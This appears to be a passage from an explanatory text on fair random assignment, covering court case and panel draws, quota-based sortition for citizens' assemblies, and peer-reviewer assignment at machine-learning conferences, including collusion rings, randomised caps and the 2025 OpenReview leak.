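Unpublicised rules for sending cases to panels can also make a statistical test misleading. A coalition that wanted the Ninth Circuit to rehear its same-sex marriage ruling relied on a statistical argument about how the court had selected its panels, according to Wiggin and Dana's *How fair are appellate panel selections*. Critics had noticed how often Judge Stephen Reinhardt, a well-known liberal, sat on important cases. National Review, citing the *New York Times*, gives a partial explanation. Until shortly before the dispute, the clerk's office had sent fast-track cases to the available panel with the most senior presiding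 judge, and Reinhardt was one of the court's most senior active judges. A calculation that gave every judge equal odds would therefore have rested on a false assumption.

### Judge Cannon and odds calculated afterwards

Judge Aileen Cannon, whom Donald Trump appointed, drew both his suit over the seized papers and the classified documents prosecution. Christensen (2023), in *Judge Cannon beat the odds to draw new Trump case*, counted 25 active and senior judges in the district and called the odds of this "remote". If each case were equally likely to go to any of the 25, the chance of her drawing both would be 1/25 × 1/25, or one in 625.

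That is the probability that a judge named before either draw would get both cases, but nobody had named Cannon beforehand. Some judge had to get the first case, and if all 25 judges were equally likely to get the second, the chance that it would go to the same judge was 4%. Quotas for senior judges can shrink the pool. If only ten judges had been eligible for the second case, the chance would have been 10%.

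People also notice coincidences only when they happen. Suppose that 50 famous people each have two cases in a court with 25 equally likely judges. The chance that at least one of them gets the same judge twice is 87%, and the newspapers will write about that person. The same error can be made in the example of the ten sensitive cases. The 1.3% chance of getting four or more applies to a judge whom the inspector suspected in advance. The chance that at least one of the ten judges will get four or more is about 13%.

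A suspicion raised by one coincidence is still worth testing on later cases. If 25 judges are equally likely to be assigned, a judge suspected in advance has a one in 625 chance of getting both of the next two cases. With ten judges, the chance is one in 100. But a fair test of Cannon's assignments would have to count every case involving Trump in that district, including any that went to other judges, and use the actual odds on each date. Without those odds, the coincidence justifies inspecting the court's records but is a poor basis for accusing anyone.

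### What an assignment log should contain

If a court records each judge's probability in every draw, testing becomes much simpler. The expected number of cases for a judge is the sum of those probabilities. For independent draws, the standard deviation is

√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) + … + *p*ₙ(1 − *p*ₙ)].

Suppose a judge had a 10% chance of being assigned each of 60 cases and, while several colleagues were away, a 25% chance of being assigned each of another 40. The judge would receive 16 cases on average, with a standard deviation of 3.6, so receiving 20 would not be unusual. An outsider who assumed a 10% chance throughout would expect 10 cases and calculate only a 0.2% chance of the judge receiving 20 or more.

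The studies also show which other details researchers have lacked. Marcondes and colleagues could not separate related cases, and Chilton and Levy could not tell one draw from several sittings or reconstruct the panels as originally scheduled. A log that is useful for an audit would record these details along with the inputs to the draw:

| Entry | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Case number, class, and the times of filing and assignment | To define sensitive cases by general criteria and find unexplained delays |
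| Route: draw, related case, urgent duty or manual assignment | To test the random cases alone and review the others separately |
| Earlier case and approving official, if the case is related | To check whether the cases really are related |
| Eligible judges in order, with a reason for each absence | To reconstruct the pool |
| Each judge's probability, and the version of the rule and program | To calculate the right null hypothesis |
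| Random value, its source and the number of the draw | To repeat the calculation |
| Every run, including cancelled and failed ones | To find secret redraws |
| For panels, the sittings that each draw covers | To avoid counting one draw several times |
| Every later change, with the time, the reason and the person who ordered it | To compare the judge drawn with the judge who decided |

Some of these entries, such as a judge's illness, may have to stay confidential, but an independent auditor could see them. Publishing a hash of the log each day would expose any entry that staff rewrote later.

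An auditor with such a log can investigate a single case, which no statistical test can do. If the log shows two draws for a lawsuit and no reason for cancelling the first, the auditor can ask the official who ordered the second to explain it. Statistics are still useful because the log records decisions without proving they were justified. For example, a court president might approve nine in ten requests to leave a case when the likely replacement is a political ally, and three in ten otherwise. Each approval may have a respectable reason in the log, so only a comparison of many requests would reveal the pattern.

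## Drawing a panel that is both random and balanced

A fair draw can still produce a lopsided panel. Suppose a court has seven Republican appointees and five Democratic appointees. If it draws three judges at random, all three will be appointees of the same party about 20% of the time. A court may want to prevent this, since a single appointee of the other party can change how a panel votes. It may also want quotas for expertise, region or sex. But any quota changes the judges' chances of being drawn, and someone has to decide what the new chances will be.

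### Panels with judges from both parties

Tiller and Cross (1999) argued in *A modest proposal for improving American justice* that federal appeals courts should limit random assignment and acknowledge the partisan side of judging, because complete randomness sometimes puts three judges of the same political orientation on one panel. Patricia Wald, a judge on the Washington appeals court they had mainly studied, replied in *A Response to Tiller and Cross* (1999). Miles and Sunstein later revived the idea that every three-judge panel should include judges from both parties, according to Posner's *Does Political Bias in the Judiciary Matter?*

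The main objection is that such a rule labels judges as partisans. A judge who fills a seat reserved for Democratic appointees may feel expected to vote like one, and losing parties may find it easier to dismiss a ruling as politics, even though the press already routinely reports which president appointed a judge. Judges also often vote differently than the label suggests.

A plan to balance the Supreme Court by party also has a legal problem. Epps and Sitaraman (2019) proposed a "Balanced Bench", but they thought it seemed unconstitutional on a straightforward reading of the clause on appointing justices, as Fix the Court (2019), a group that campaigns for court reform, points out. A rule for drawing panels should largely avoid that problem, because every judge in the pool already holds office.

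Requiring both parties on each panel doesn't settle how often each mixed panel should sit. The 12-judge court has 175 possible mixed panels. If it makes them all equally likely, the Democratic appointees get more work, because there are fewer of them to fill the seats that the rule guarantees. The court can equalise the workloads by choosing panels with two Republican appointees 75% of the time, but this has a side effect:

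| Method | Chance of sitting, each Republican appointee | Chance of sitting, each Democratic appointee | Panels with a Republican majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random draw | 25% | 25% | 64% |
| All mixed panels equally likely | 23% | 28% | 60% |
| Mixed panels, equal workloads | 25% | 25% | 75% |

All-Republican panels disappear, but some of the Republican judges who would have sat on them join other panels instead, turning some Democratic majorities into Republican ones. Whether this helps Democratic litigants depends on how much influence one outvoted judge has on the others. An official who can choose between the last two methods can therefore affect many results without interfering in any draw.

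### Quotas in citizens' assemblies

The most developed methods for this kind of draw come from citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people study a policy question and make recommendations. Organisers invite thousands of people at random. Usually only 2–5% accept, and some groups, such as graduates, accept more often than others. Those who accept form the pool from which the panel is drawn. To make the panel resemble the population, organisers set quotas, such as 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40.

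Older selection programs added people one at a time, trying to avoid breaking a quota later. They usually found a valid panel, but nobody controlled each volunteer's chance of being on it. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, turned the order around:

1. Find panels that satisfy all the quotas.
2. Give each panel a probability. A volunteer's chance of selection is the sum of the probabilities of the panels that include them.
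3. Draw one panel according to those probabilities.

A pool of 300 has too many valid panels of 30 for a computer to list, so the program starts with a few and finds the fairest probabilities for drawing each one. It then searches for another valid panel that would make the result fairer, adds it, and repeats until no such panel exists.

"Fairest" needs a definition. The average chance is always the number of seats divided by the size of the pool, but the quotas usually prevent everyone from having exactly that chance. Researchers have mainly used three goals:

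- **Maximin** makes the lowest chance as high as possible.
- **Leximin** does the same, then makes the second-lowest chance as high as possible, then the third-lowest, and so on.
- **Nash** multiplies everyone's chances together and makes the product as large as possible. A single zero would make the whole product zero, so it never excludes anyone who could be on a valid panel.

In the 12-judge court, all three goals lead to the equal-workload method because it gives every judge a 25% chance. These goals measure fairness to the people in the pool, not which side gets the majority.

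Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues compared leximin with an older program on data from ten real assemblies. These are four of them:

| Volunteers | Seats | Average chance | Lowest chance, older program | Lowest chance, leximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | at most 0.03% | 2.6% |
| 825 | 75 | 9.1% | at most 0.03% | 2.4% |
| 342 | 170 | 49.7% | at most 2.24% | 32.5% |
| 70 | 24 | 34.3% | at most 14.9% | 20.0% |

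Across the ten, the lowest chance leximin gave any volunteer was between 26% and 65% of the average. The older program gave a median of 46% of volunteers a chance below leximin's lowest. These volunteers tended to have several attributes that were common among volunteers. They could not all have made up for their lower chance by volunteering more often, because at the typical assembly someone would have had to accept invitations about 100 times as often as the average person, which is impossible when the average acceptance rate is 2–5%.

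### A lottery over numbered panels

A volunteer who loses a draw run on a computer has little reason to believe it was fair. In 2020 the organisers of an assembly in Michigan therefore turned leximin's result into a list of 1,000 panels, numbered 000 to 999, some of them duplicates. They then used lottery machines to draw the three digits in public. A volunteer who appeared on 47 of the panels could see that their chance was 4.7%.

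Rounding the probabilities to multiples of one in a thousand could make the draw less fair. Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia proved in *Fair Sortition Made Transparent* that a suitable list changes nobody's chance of selection by more than the number of seats divided by the number of panels on the list. For 30 seats and 1,000 panels, that limit is three percentage points. An extra lottery ball allows 10,000 panels and reduces the limit to 0.3 points. In 11 actual selections, the best lists of 1,000 panels lowered the minimum chance by at most 0.21 points.

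Using lottery machines does not prove that the list of panels is neutral, however, because many different lists give every judge the same individual chance. In an ordinary draw of three from 12 judges, any two judges sit together 4.5% of the time. An official could write a list on which two judges sit together whenever either is chosen, or never sit together, while each still appears on exactly 25% of the panels. Checking individual chances would miss this kind of manipulation, which is the most useful kind because two like-minded judges form a majority on a panel of three.

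*Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) removes this discretion by making every valid panel equally likely. Its method gives the same result as drawing random panels until one meets the quotas, but is much faster. It worked on 78 of 86 real selection problems. The panels also contained a wider mix of people than those from the leximin program, which concentrates its probability on relatively few panels.

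This method gives people less equal chances of selection than leximin does. Across 47 selections, the lowest chance averaged 3.4%, compared with 8.0% for leximin. A second version keeps leximin's individual chances and makes the choice of panels as random as those chances allow, but it is slower and solved only 48 of the selections in the time allowed. The second version seems better for a panel of judges, where it matters a great deal who sits with whom, and a court is small enough for the computing time not to matter.

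### When a false answer pays

Assembly organisers usually learn volunteers' attributes by asking them. *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens’ Assemblies* (Flanigan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when some volunteers lie. In its example, an assembly on climate policy has ten seats, eight for people who are more concerned about climate change and two for people who are less concerned. Of 100 volunteers, 96 are more concerned and four are less concerned. An honest member of the larger group has an 8/96 chance of being selected, or about 8%. If that person claims to be less concerned, they compete with four others for two seats, and their chance rises to 2/5, or 40%.

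The lie also has a 40% chance of giving the larger group a ninth seat. No selection program can remove the incentive here, because the quotas themselves give members of the smaller group a higher chance of selection. Volunteers could easily guess which answer helps, and nobody could check whether they really held the opinion they gave. Doubling the number of volunteers in the same proportions would help by lowering the liar's chance of selection to 2/9, or 22%.

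With more than one quota, people can gain even more by lying, and the choice of fairness goal starts to matter. Suppose a ten-seat panel must have five graduates and five non-graduates, and also five concerned and five unconcerned people. The pool has 60 concerned graduates, 20 unconcerned graduates, 20 concerned non-graduates and no unconcerned non-graduates. To meet the quotas, the panel must have as many concerned graduates as unconcerned non-graduates. Since there are no unconcerned non-graduates, none of the 60 concerned graduates can serve.

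Now one of the 60 claims to be an unconcerned non-graduate. Whenever the liar serves, exactly one of the other 59 can serve too. Leximin wants to raise the chances of those 59, and can do so only by selecting the liar more often, so it selects the liar every time. Nash does the same. Other goals are less generous, especially if the pool is ten times as large, still with only one liar:

| Goal | Liar's chance, pool of 100 | Liar's chance, pool of 1,000 | Lowest chance, pool of 1,000 |
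|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin or Nash | 100% | 100% | 0.17% |
| All valid panels equally likely | 85% | 28% | 0.05% |
| Goldilocks | 77% | 24% | 0.04% |
| Minimise the highest chance | 24% | 2.5% | 0.004% |

Flanigan, Liang and colleagues found the same weakness in data from eight real selections. Even with much larger pools, leximin and Nash remained highly vulnerable to someone who claimed the most underrepresented value of every attribute. A volunteer can try this without seeing the program, by guessing which kinds of people tend not to volunteer. As the pool grows, minimising the highest chance of selection reduces the possible gain from lying about as fast as any method can, but in all eight selections it left at least one person with no chance.

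### Neither too little nor too much

Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, proposed the goal called Goldilocks to limit both extremes. In its basic form it minimises

(highest chance ÷ average chance) + (average chance ÷ lowest chance).

In the pool of 1,000, the average chance of selection is 1%. Goldilocks gives the liar a 24% chance and the honest concerned graduates 0.04%, so the highest chance is about 24 times the average and the average is about 24 times the lowest. Selecting the liar more often would increase the first ratio by more than it reduced the second.

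Baharav and Flanigan also proved limits on what a group of *c* liars can gain in a pool of *n* people. No liar's chance rises by more than a constant times √*c*/*n*, and nobody's chance falls below about 1/(*n*√*c*). These limits assume that every combination of attributes in the pool is common enough, and that everyone would have some chance if all answered honestly. The graduate example breaks the second condition, which is why the liar still does so well there. On real assembly data, Goldilocks in most cases came close to both the highest achievable minimum chance and the lowest achievable maximum chance, and turning its result into a public lottery worsened these chances little or not at all.

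De Azevedo and Gölz later proved that, under conditions similar to those in the earlier work by Flanigan's group, making all valid panels equally likely also limits manipulation in large pools about as well as any method can. Small pools may get little protection, since the 85% in the table is hardly better than 100%. An organiser who expects volunteers to lie would probably gain more by recruiting more of them, or by dropping a quota based on an answer nobody can check, than by switching between these goals.

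### Judges and auditors

A court already knows which president appointed each judge, and a regulator can check an auditor's licence and address. Lying about such attributes is therefore much less of a problem than in a citizens' assembly. Judges also don't volunteer for individual cases, so a court doesn't have to correct for a skewed pool of volunteers.

But a candidate can still acquire a real attribute to improve its chance of selection. If a regulator reserves one seat for an auditor from a region that has only two, a third firm could open an office there and get a one-in-three chance of that seat. Expertise is also harder to check than a licence. *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) notes that selection methods take the categories as given. Somebody has to choose them, so an official who couldn't influence the draw might still influence the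 quotas.

Limiting each judge's chance of selection is useful even when nobody can lie. If only one of the 12 judges were a Democratic appointee, a mixed-panel rule would put that judge on every panel, and anyone who wanted to bribe or threaten a member would know whom to approach. Changing the probabilities could not fix this, so the court would have to relax the rule or borrow judges from elsewhere. A low chance of selection matters less, because a judge has no personal claim to sit on a particular case, though colleagues will want the work shared evenly.

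Courts can also use the numbered lottery more easily than assemblies can, because they have far fewer possible panels. The court with seven Republican and five Democratic appointees could list each panel with two Republican appointees twice and each panel with two Democratic appointees once. The list would have 280 entries, and every judge would appear in 70 of them. A public random number could then select one entry, and anyone could count how often each pair of judges appears together.

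Replacing a judge is harder than drawing the original panel, because a quota makes the substitute easier to predict. If the only Democratic appointee on a panel steps aside, the replacement must be one of the court's four other Democratic appointees. A litigant who wants a particular one of them then has a 25% chance of getting that judge, compared with 11% if any of the nine remaining judges could fill the seat. Redrawing the whole panel would make the replacement less predictable, but then a litigant could get rid of all three judges by disqualifying one. Citizens' assemblies have a similar problem when members drop out, and *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) studies how to choose substitutes in advance.

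## Assigning expert reviewers without letting them choose their papers

A quota can guarantee that a panel includes a scientist, but a scientific paper may need one of the few dozen people who work on the same problem. *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* reports that ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, received 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers, or about four reviews per submission. If 100 of these reviewers understood a particular paper well, and the conference drew four names uniformly at random from all 18,054, the chance of getting even one of the 100 would be only 2%.

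The conference therefore has to favour experts, and it identifies them partly by what reviewers say about themselves. Many reviewers have also submitted papers. A reviewer who exaggerates their interest in a friend's paper may get to judge it, and the friend can return the favour.

### How software matches papers with reviewers

*Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions* (Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah, 2024) describes the usual process, in which software first estimates each reviewer's expertise from text. A widely used model called SPECTER turns a paper's title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, and it is trained to give similar lists to papers that cite each other. The software compares the submission with each of the reviewer's recent papers and takes the average or highest similarity.

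Reviewers then look through the titles and abstracts and bid on papers, with options that range from "eager" to "not willing". The conference rules out anyone with a known conflict of interest, such as the paper's own authors, and combines the remaining information into one similarity score for each pair of reviewer and paper. Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies*, give the formula that the AI conference AAAI used in 2022:

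similarity = (0.75 × text score + 0.25 × subject score)^(1/*B*).

*B* is 1 for no bid, 4 for an "eager" bid and 0.05 for a "not willing" bid. A reviewer who would score 0.4 without a bid reaches 0.80 by bidding "eager", and overtakes a specialist who scores 0.7 without a bid. A "not willing" bid reduces the score almost to zero, so a reviewer can also use these bids to avoid every other paper.

Finally, an optimiser finds the assignment with the highest total similarity that gives each paper enough reviewers and no reviewer too many papers. The standard optimiser uses no randomness, so a reviewer who can raise their similarity score for a paper far enough is certain to get it.

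### How collusion rings get each other's papers

Michael Littman, who had helped organise several large conferences, described a collusion ring in Communications of the ACM in 2021. Members tell each other the titles of their papers, even though authors' names are supposed to be secret. They hide their conflicts of interest and bid to review each other's papers, sometimes from duplicate accounts. Those assigned one write very positive reviews and may lobby the area chairs, who supervise the reviewers. Some have sent threatening emails to honest reviewers, or temporarily changed their names on the conference system during discussions.

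Littman did not name the conference, and its organisers have not published their evidence. But other investigations have found similar fraud. Staff at OpenReview, a platform many AI conferences use, looked into several of them in 2024 and 2025 and found 94 reviewer and senior reviewer profiles with fake identities.

The choice of reviewers matters a good deal even when everyone is honest. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, had two independent committees judge the same 10% of submissions. One committee rejected almost 60% of the papers that the other accepted. If both had chosen papers at random, at the acceptance rates of 15–25% that Littman gives for such conferences, one would have rejected about 75–85% of the papers that the other accepted.

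Some venues have responded by abolishing bids, including the computer vision conference CVPR and ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers about language technology. They still rely on text matching, but Hsieh and colleagues showed that colluders can manipulate that too. In tests on NeurIPS data, a colluding author and reviewer could usually move the reviewer from about hundredth place in the ranking for the author's paper into the top five. Readers complained about the manipulated abstracts more often than about ordinary ones, but they complained about enough ordinary ones that an accused author could plausibly deny manipulation. Averaging over a reviewer's papers makes manipulation harder than using the best match, but conferences generally prefer the best match because it seems to identify experts more accurately. The platform the researchers alerted has since added safeguards.

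### Capping every reviewer's chance

*Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for limiting how much reviewers can achieve by lying, given that some will lie. The method first chooses a probability for each pair of reviewer and paper, then randomly draws an assignment with those probabilities.

Let *S*ᵣₚ be the similarity between reviewer *r* and paper *p*, and *F*ᵣₚ the probability that *r* gets *p*. If each paper needs *ℓ* reviewers and nobody may review more than *k* papers, the method maximises the expected total similarity,

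sum over all pairs of *S*ᵣₚ × *F*ᵣₚ,

under these conditions:

- for each paper, the probabilities of all reviewers add up to *ℓ*;
- for each reviewer, the probabilities of all papers add up to at most *k*;
- no probability is below 0 or above a cap *q*.

This is a linear programme, an optimisation problem whose goal and conditions are all weighted sums, and standard software solves it quickly. Organisers can also set a lower cap for particular pairs, such as people who have worked together.

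Take three papers and three reviewers, with one review for each paper and one paper for each reviewer. Each reviewer has a similarity of 1.0 with one paper and 0.6 with the other two. The ordinary optimiser gives everyone their best match, for a total of 3.0. With *q* = 0.5, one of the best solutions is:

| | Paper A | Paper B | Paper C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Reviewer 2 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
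| Reviewer 3 | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Each paper has an expected similarity of 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, so the total is 2.4. Now suppose reviewer 1 knows little about paper A, which a friend wrote, and has a similarity of 1.0 with it only because of a false bid. The ordinary optimiser would certainly assign the paper to reviewer 1, but the cap reduces the probability to 0.5.

The method follows a loop of undecided pairs: reviewer 1, paper A, reviewer 3, paper C, reviewer 2, paper B, and back to reviewer 1. It alternately raises and lowers the probabilities around the loop by the same amount, so the total for each reviewer and each paper stays the same. Here it can move them by 50 percentage points in either direction. One direction gives everyone their best match, and the other moves everyone to a different paper. The organisers toss a single fair coin to decide between them, because a separate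 toss for each of the three papers would give every reviewer exactly one paper only a quarter of the time.

In a larger problem the steps may be unequal. Suppose a pair's probability can rise by 0.2 or fall by 0.3 before some pair in the loop reaches 0 or 1. The method takes the upward step 60% of the time and the downward step 40% of the time, so the average change is zero (0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.3). Each round settles at least one more pair, and once all are settled, every pair has had exactly the chance of being assigned that the linear programme gave it.

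In the three-paper example, the expected total is 1.8 + 1.2*q*. It falls to 2.2 at *q* = 1/3, where every reviewer has an equal chance of getting each paper. A lower cap is impossible because three reviewers could not supply a full review for each paper.

### What the cap costs and what it leaves open

Large conferences lose less quality than this small example because they usually have several good reviewers for a paper. On data from ICLR 2018, with 911 papers and 2,435 reviewers, a cap of 50% kept 90.8% of the highest possible similarity.

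Jecmen and colleagues also added simulated bids to that data, including those of one cheat who bid for a target paper and against all others. Under the ordinary optimiser, a reviewer ranked eighth for text similarity to the paper never got it without bidding and always got it by cheating. The reviewer ranked hundredth got it by cheating more than a quarter of the time. The cap limited every cheat's chance of getting the paper to 50%, though it slightly raised the chances of some reviewers from distant fields, who would rarely have succeeded anyway. Nobody can measure how much the method reduces cheating at a real conference, because organisers don't know who is cheating.

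The cap applies to each pairing of reviewer and paper separately, so colluders with many papers can still expect some successes. If a reviewer has a 50% chance of getting each of six papers by the same accomplice, the reviewer gets three on average and, if the chances are independent, at least one 98% of the time. Organisers could also require that a reviewer's probabilities for all papers by one author sum to at most 0.5. The chance of getting any of them would then be at most 50%, however many the accomplice submitted. But colluders could spread their papers among several authors, and the extra conditions would mean that less expert reviewers get some papers.

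Two colluders on one paper are more dangerous than one, because they can outvote an honest third reviewer. If each has an independent 50% chance of being assigned the paper, both get it 25% of the time. Jecmen and colleagues proved that limiting this chance for arbitrary pairs of reviewers is computationally intractable in general. It becomes practical if the organisers divide reviewers into groups, for instance by university, and allow only one from each group on a paper. With random groups of 15 on the ICLR data, this restriction did not reduce the quality of the assignment any further.

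### Spreading the probability more widely

A single cap on assignment probabilities can also produce less randomness than is possible without lowering quality. *A One-Size-Fits-All Approach to Improving Randomness in Paper Assignment* (Xu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a conference with two fields, one with three papers and three equally good reviewers, the other with two of each. Keeping the best quality requires a cap of at least 50%, because only two people can review each paper in the smaller field. In the larger field, each reviewer could have a one-in-three chance of each paper with no loss of quality. But the linear programme scores that the same as splitting each paper between two reviewers at 50% each, and software tends to return the less random answer.

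Perturbed maximisation replaces each probability *x* in the objective with a function that grows more slowly as *x* rises, such as *x* − 0.1*x*². If all the similarities are 1, a paper assigned with equal probability to three reviewers scores 3 × (1/3 − 0.1/9) = 0.967, while one assigned with equal probability to two scores 2 × (0.5 − 0.025) = 0.95, so maximising the objective favours the wider spread. In data from one conference, the method matched the capped method's highest probability and did better on every other measure of randomness. In data from ICLR 2018, it also did better on those other measures but raised the highest probability by 0.02.

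*A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that NeurIPS used this function in 2024 and 2025. It randomises only mildly. When a reviewer is certain to get a paper, the last bit of probability is worth 80% as much as the first, so the optimiser will share the paper only if someone else has more than 80% of that reviewer's similarity. In the three-paper example the alternatives have 60%, so without a cap the function would change nothing. Nor would it change the assignment of a colluder whose false bid beats every rival by a wide margin, so a conference that relies on perturbation still needs a cap.

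Another approach forbids suspicious patterns in the assignment. *Combating Collusion Rings is Hard but Possible* (Boehmer, Bredereck and Nichterlein, 2021) studies assignments without review cycles. In a review cycle, each person reviews the next one's paper and the last reviews the first's. AAAI banned direct swaps between two people in 2021, but a ring of three can evade such a ban.

Cui and colleagues compared the approaches on an artificial conference with 20,000 papers and 22,000 reviewers, using a loose cap of 90% for the randomised methods. Their method, RAMP, combines perturbation with penalties for putting past co-authors on the same paper and for swaps, in which two people bid on each other's papers and both get them.

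| Method | Share of highest possible similarity | Swaps | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary optimiser | 100% | 86 | 10 minutes |
| Cap | 99.9% | 86 | 10 minutes |
| Perturbed maximisation | 98.0% | 117 | 29 minutes |
| Explicit rules, as at AAAI 2021 | 98.5% | 0 | 4.8 hours |
| RAMP | 97.4% | 1 | 18 minutes |

Mild randomisation did nothing to prevent swaps, and removing the swaps lowered quality only slightly. The artificial data contained no colluders, so all these swaps were coincidences. A real conference that treated every swap as cheating would therefore accuse many innocent people.

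### Using the draw as an experiment

Organisers usually choose the weights for text and bids by checking whether a few assignments seem sensible. A randomised assignment lets them test other weights afterwards. Saveski and colleagues did this for AAAI 2022, which assigned 8,450 papers with a cap of 52%, and for a 2021 workshop with 95 papers and a cap of 50%.

Suppose a reviewer and a paper had a 50% chance of being paired in the actual draw, and a different policy would have paired them for certain. If the draw picked that pair, the analysis counts its review twice, to stand in for similar pairs that were not drawn. In general, each review's weight is the pair's probability under the alternative policy divided by its probability under the real one. This weighting doesn't work for pairs that had no chance in the real draw, so for those the researchers calculated a range of plausible results,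 assuming for example that reviewers with similar scores write similarly good reviews.

They found that giving more weight to text would have selected reviewers who rated their own expertise higher. At the workshop, which weighted text and bids equally, the clearest improvement came from giving text between 75% and 90% of the weight. Randomising the assignment reduced expertise very little at either venue. The 9% loss of similarity in the ICLR data may therefore overstate how much a cap harms review quality, because similarity scores are rough predictions of how well someone will review. Self-rated expertise is also an imperfect measure, and colluders have a strong incentive to exaggerate it.

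These results support giving bids less influence, which would also weaken the simplest form of collusion. But this change would give people more reason to manipulate text matching.

### Looking for rings in the bids

If organisers could identify the colluders, they could block them without randomising everyone else's assignments. In *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding*, Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2024) inserted artificial rings into two sets of bidding data and tried to find them with established fraud-detection algorithms.

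The algorithms did poorly even when ten colluders bid on all of one another's papers. The best one returned groups that overlapped with the real ring by 31% on average. Overlap is the number of people in both groups divided by the number in either, so an algorithm that named ten people and got five right would score 33%. Colluders who avoided detection by every algorithm still got to review up to 30% of the ring's papers in one dataset and 24% in the other. Up to 54% of these colluders in the first dataset and 35% in the second had at least one of their own papers reviewed by another member of the ring.

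Honest specialists produce similar bidding patterns because they share interests and want to read each other's work. *CABAL* (2026), which simulates rings of people with overlapping expertise, likewise finds that reciprocal bids are not enough evidence of collusion, and recommends using suspicious patterns only to start an investigation. The rarer collusion is, the larger the share of flagged reviewers who are innocent. If 100 of 18,000 reviewers are colluding, a test that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 1% of honest reviewers would flag 80 colluders and 179 innocent people.

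*Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (2026) examines results instead of bids, measuring how the outcome changes without a suspected group. The method seems to find both obvious and subtle rings without knowing the members beforehand, but no conference has adopted it yet. One proposed use is to keep suspected members from reviewing borderline papers connected with the group, which would harm an innocent reviewer less than a public accusation.

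### Strangers who trade reviews

Reviewers no longer need to know each other to collude. Xing and Brian (2026) report in *Looking for Bidding Teammates* that reviewers openly recruit strangers on WhatsApp, Telegram and X. They offer to bid on a stranger's paper and give it a high score if the stranger does the same for them. Conflict-of-interest checks cannot catch these pairs because the two people have no previous connection.

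Colluders may keep such deals in order to get help next time. If they dealt only once, each would do better to break the promise after being assigned the partner's paper, however much they value a publication. Writing a dishonest review takes effort and risks punishment, and it doesn't affect the partner's separate decision about the colluder's own paper. But conference deadlines recur every few months, authors see the reviews of their own papers, and members of the recruitment group remember who failed to deliver.

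Random assignment makes it harder for colluding reviewers to tell whether a partner kept a promise to bid on their paper. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that your partner bid on your paper, but they did not get it. If a bid succeeds 90% of the time, and nobody gets the paper without one, the chance that they bid falls to 9%. If a cap limits success to 50%, it falls only to 33%, because a partner who did bid often loses the draw too. Colluders then either punish many loyal partners or let cheats continue, and both weaken the arrangement.

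In Xing and Brian's simulated conference, a two-person deal raised the chance of acceptance by 3.2 percentage points. Collusion displaced 70 honest papers but changed the average quality of accepted papers by only 0.002, so the statistics that conferences publish would not reveal it. Against colluders who combined several kinds of disguise, no detector scored above 0.322 on a scale where 1 means catching every colluder and accusing nobody else.

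### The 2025 identity leak

Randomisation can also protect reviewers' anonymity. If a conference publishes its similarity scores and its software is deterministic, an author can rerun the assignment and learn who reviewed a paper. If each reviewer's chance of being assigned a given paper is capped at 50%, nobody can be more than 50% sure that a particular person reviewed it from this information alone.

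A cap offers no protection if someone steals the assignments. On 27 November 2025, ICLR learned that a bug in OpenReview exposed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. Someone had already collected the details of more than 10,000 ICLR papers, 45% of the total, and was circulating them online. Third parties harassed reviewers and offered them bribes, and the organisers learned of possible collusion between authors and reviewers. People may have known about the bug since 11 November, more than two weeks before OpenReview fixed it.

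The organisers froze the discussions, restored every review to its state before the discussion period, and gave each paper a new area chair so that nobody would know whom to influence. They decided against replacing all the reviewers because it would have created too much extra work. Restoring the reviews erased honest changes of mind along with any that resulted from threats or bribes. The new area chairs had to read the earlier discussion and judge where it would have led. ICLR later found that acceptances followed reviewers' opinions much as in previous years, and it banned community members who had tried to collude or intimidate others.

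A leak's effect depends on its timing as well as its size. In its *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025), ACL Rolling Review said the leak had a very minor effect on its review process because reviewers had already completed nearly all their reviews.

### Reviews written by AI

Careful matching achieves little if the chosen expert lets a language model write the review. Xing and Brian cite estimates that 15% to 21% of reviews at recent leading conferences show signs of AI assistance. If two reviewers of the same paper use the same model, their opinions may be less independent than they appear. Language models also make it easier for colluders to write favourable reviews that will convince the other reviewers.

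ICLR ran two AI detectors on all its 2026 reviews and told area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely machine-written. Because detectors make mistakes, the area chairs treated a flag as one possible sign of a poor review, not as proof of misconduct.

Under its *Intro LLM Policy*, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) let authors insist on the stricter of two AI-use policies for 2026 and matched their papers with reviewers willing to follow it. This leaves fewer possible reviewers for those papers, so each is more likely to be assigned. If 50 people are suited to a paper that needs four reviews, each has an 8% chance of being assigned to it on average. If only 20 of them accept the stricter policy, the average chance for those 20 is 20%. A colluding author and reviewer might therefore gain by both choosing whichever policy fewer suitable people will accept.

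Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that 398 ICML reviewers who were also authors broke the rules on AI. The conference rejected the 497 papers connected with them, about 2% of all submissions.

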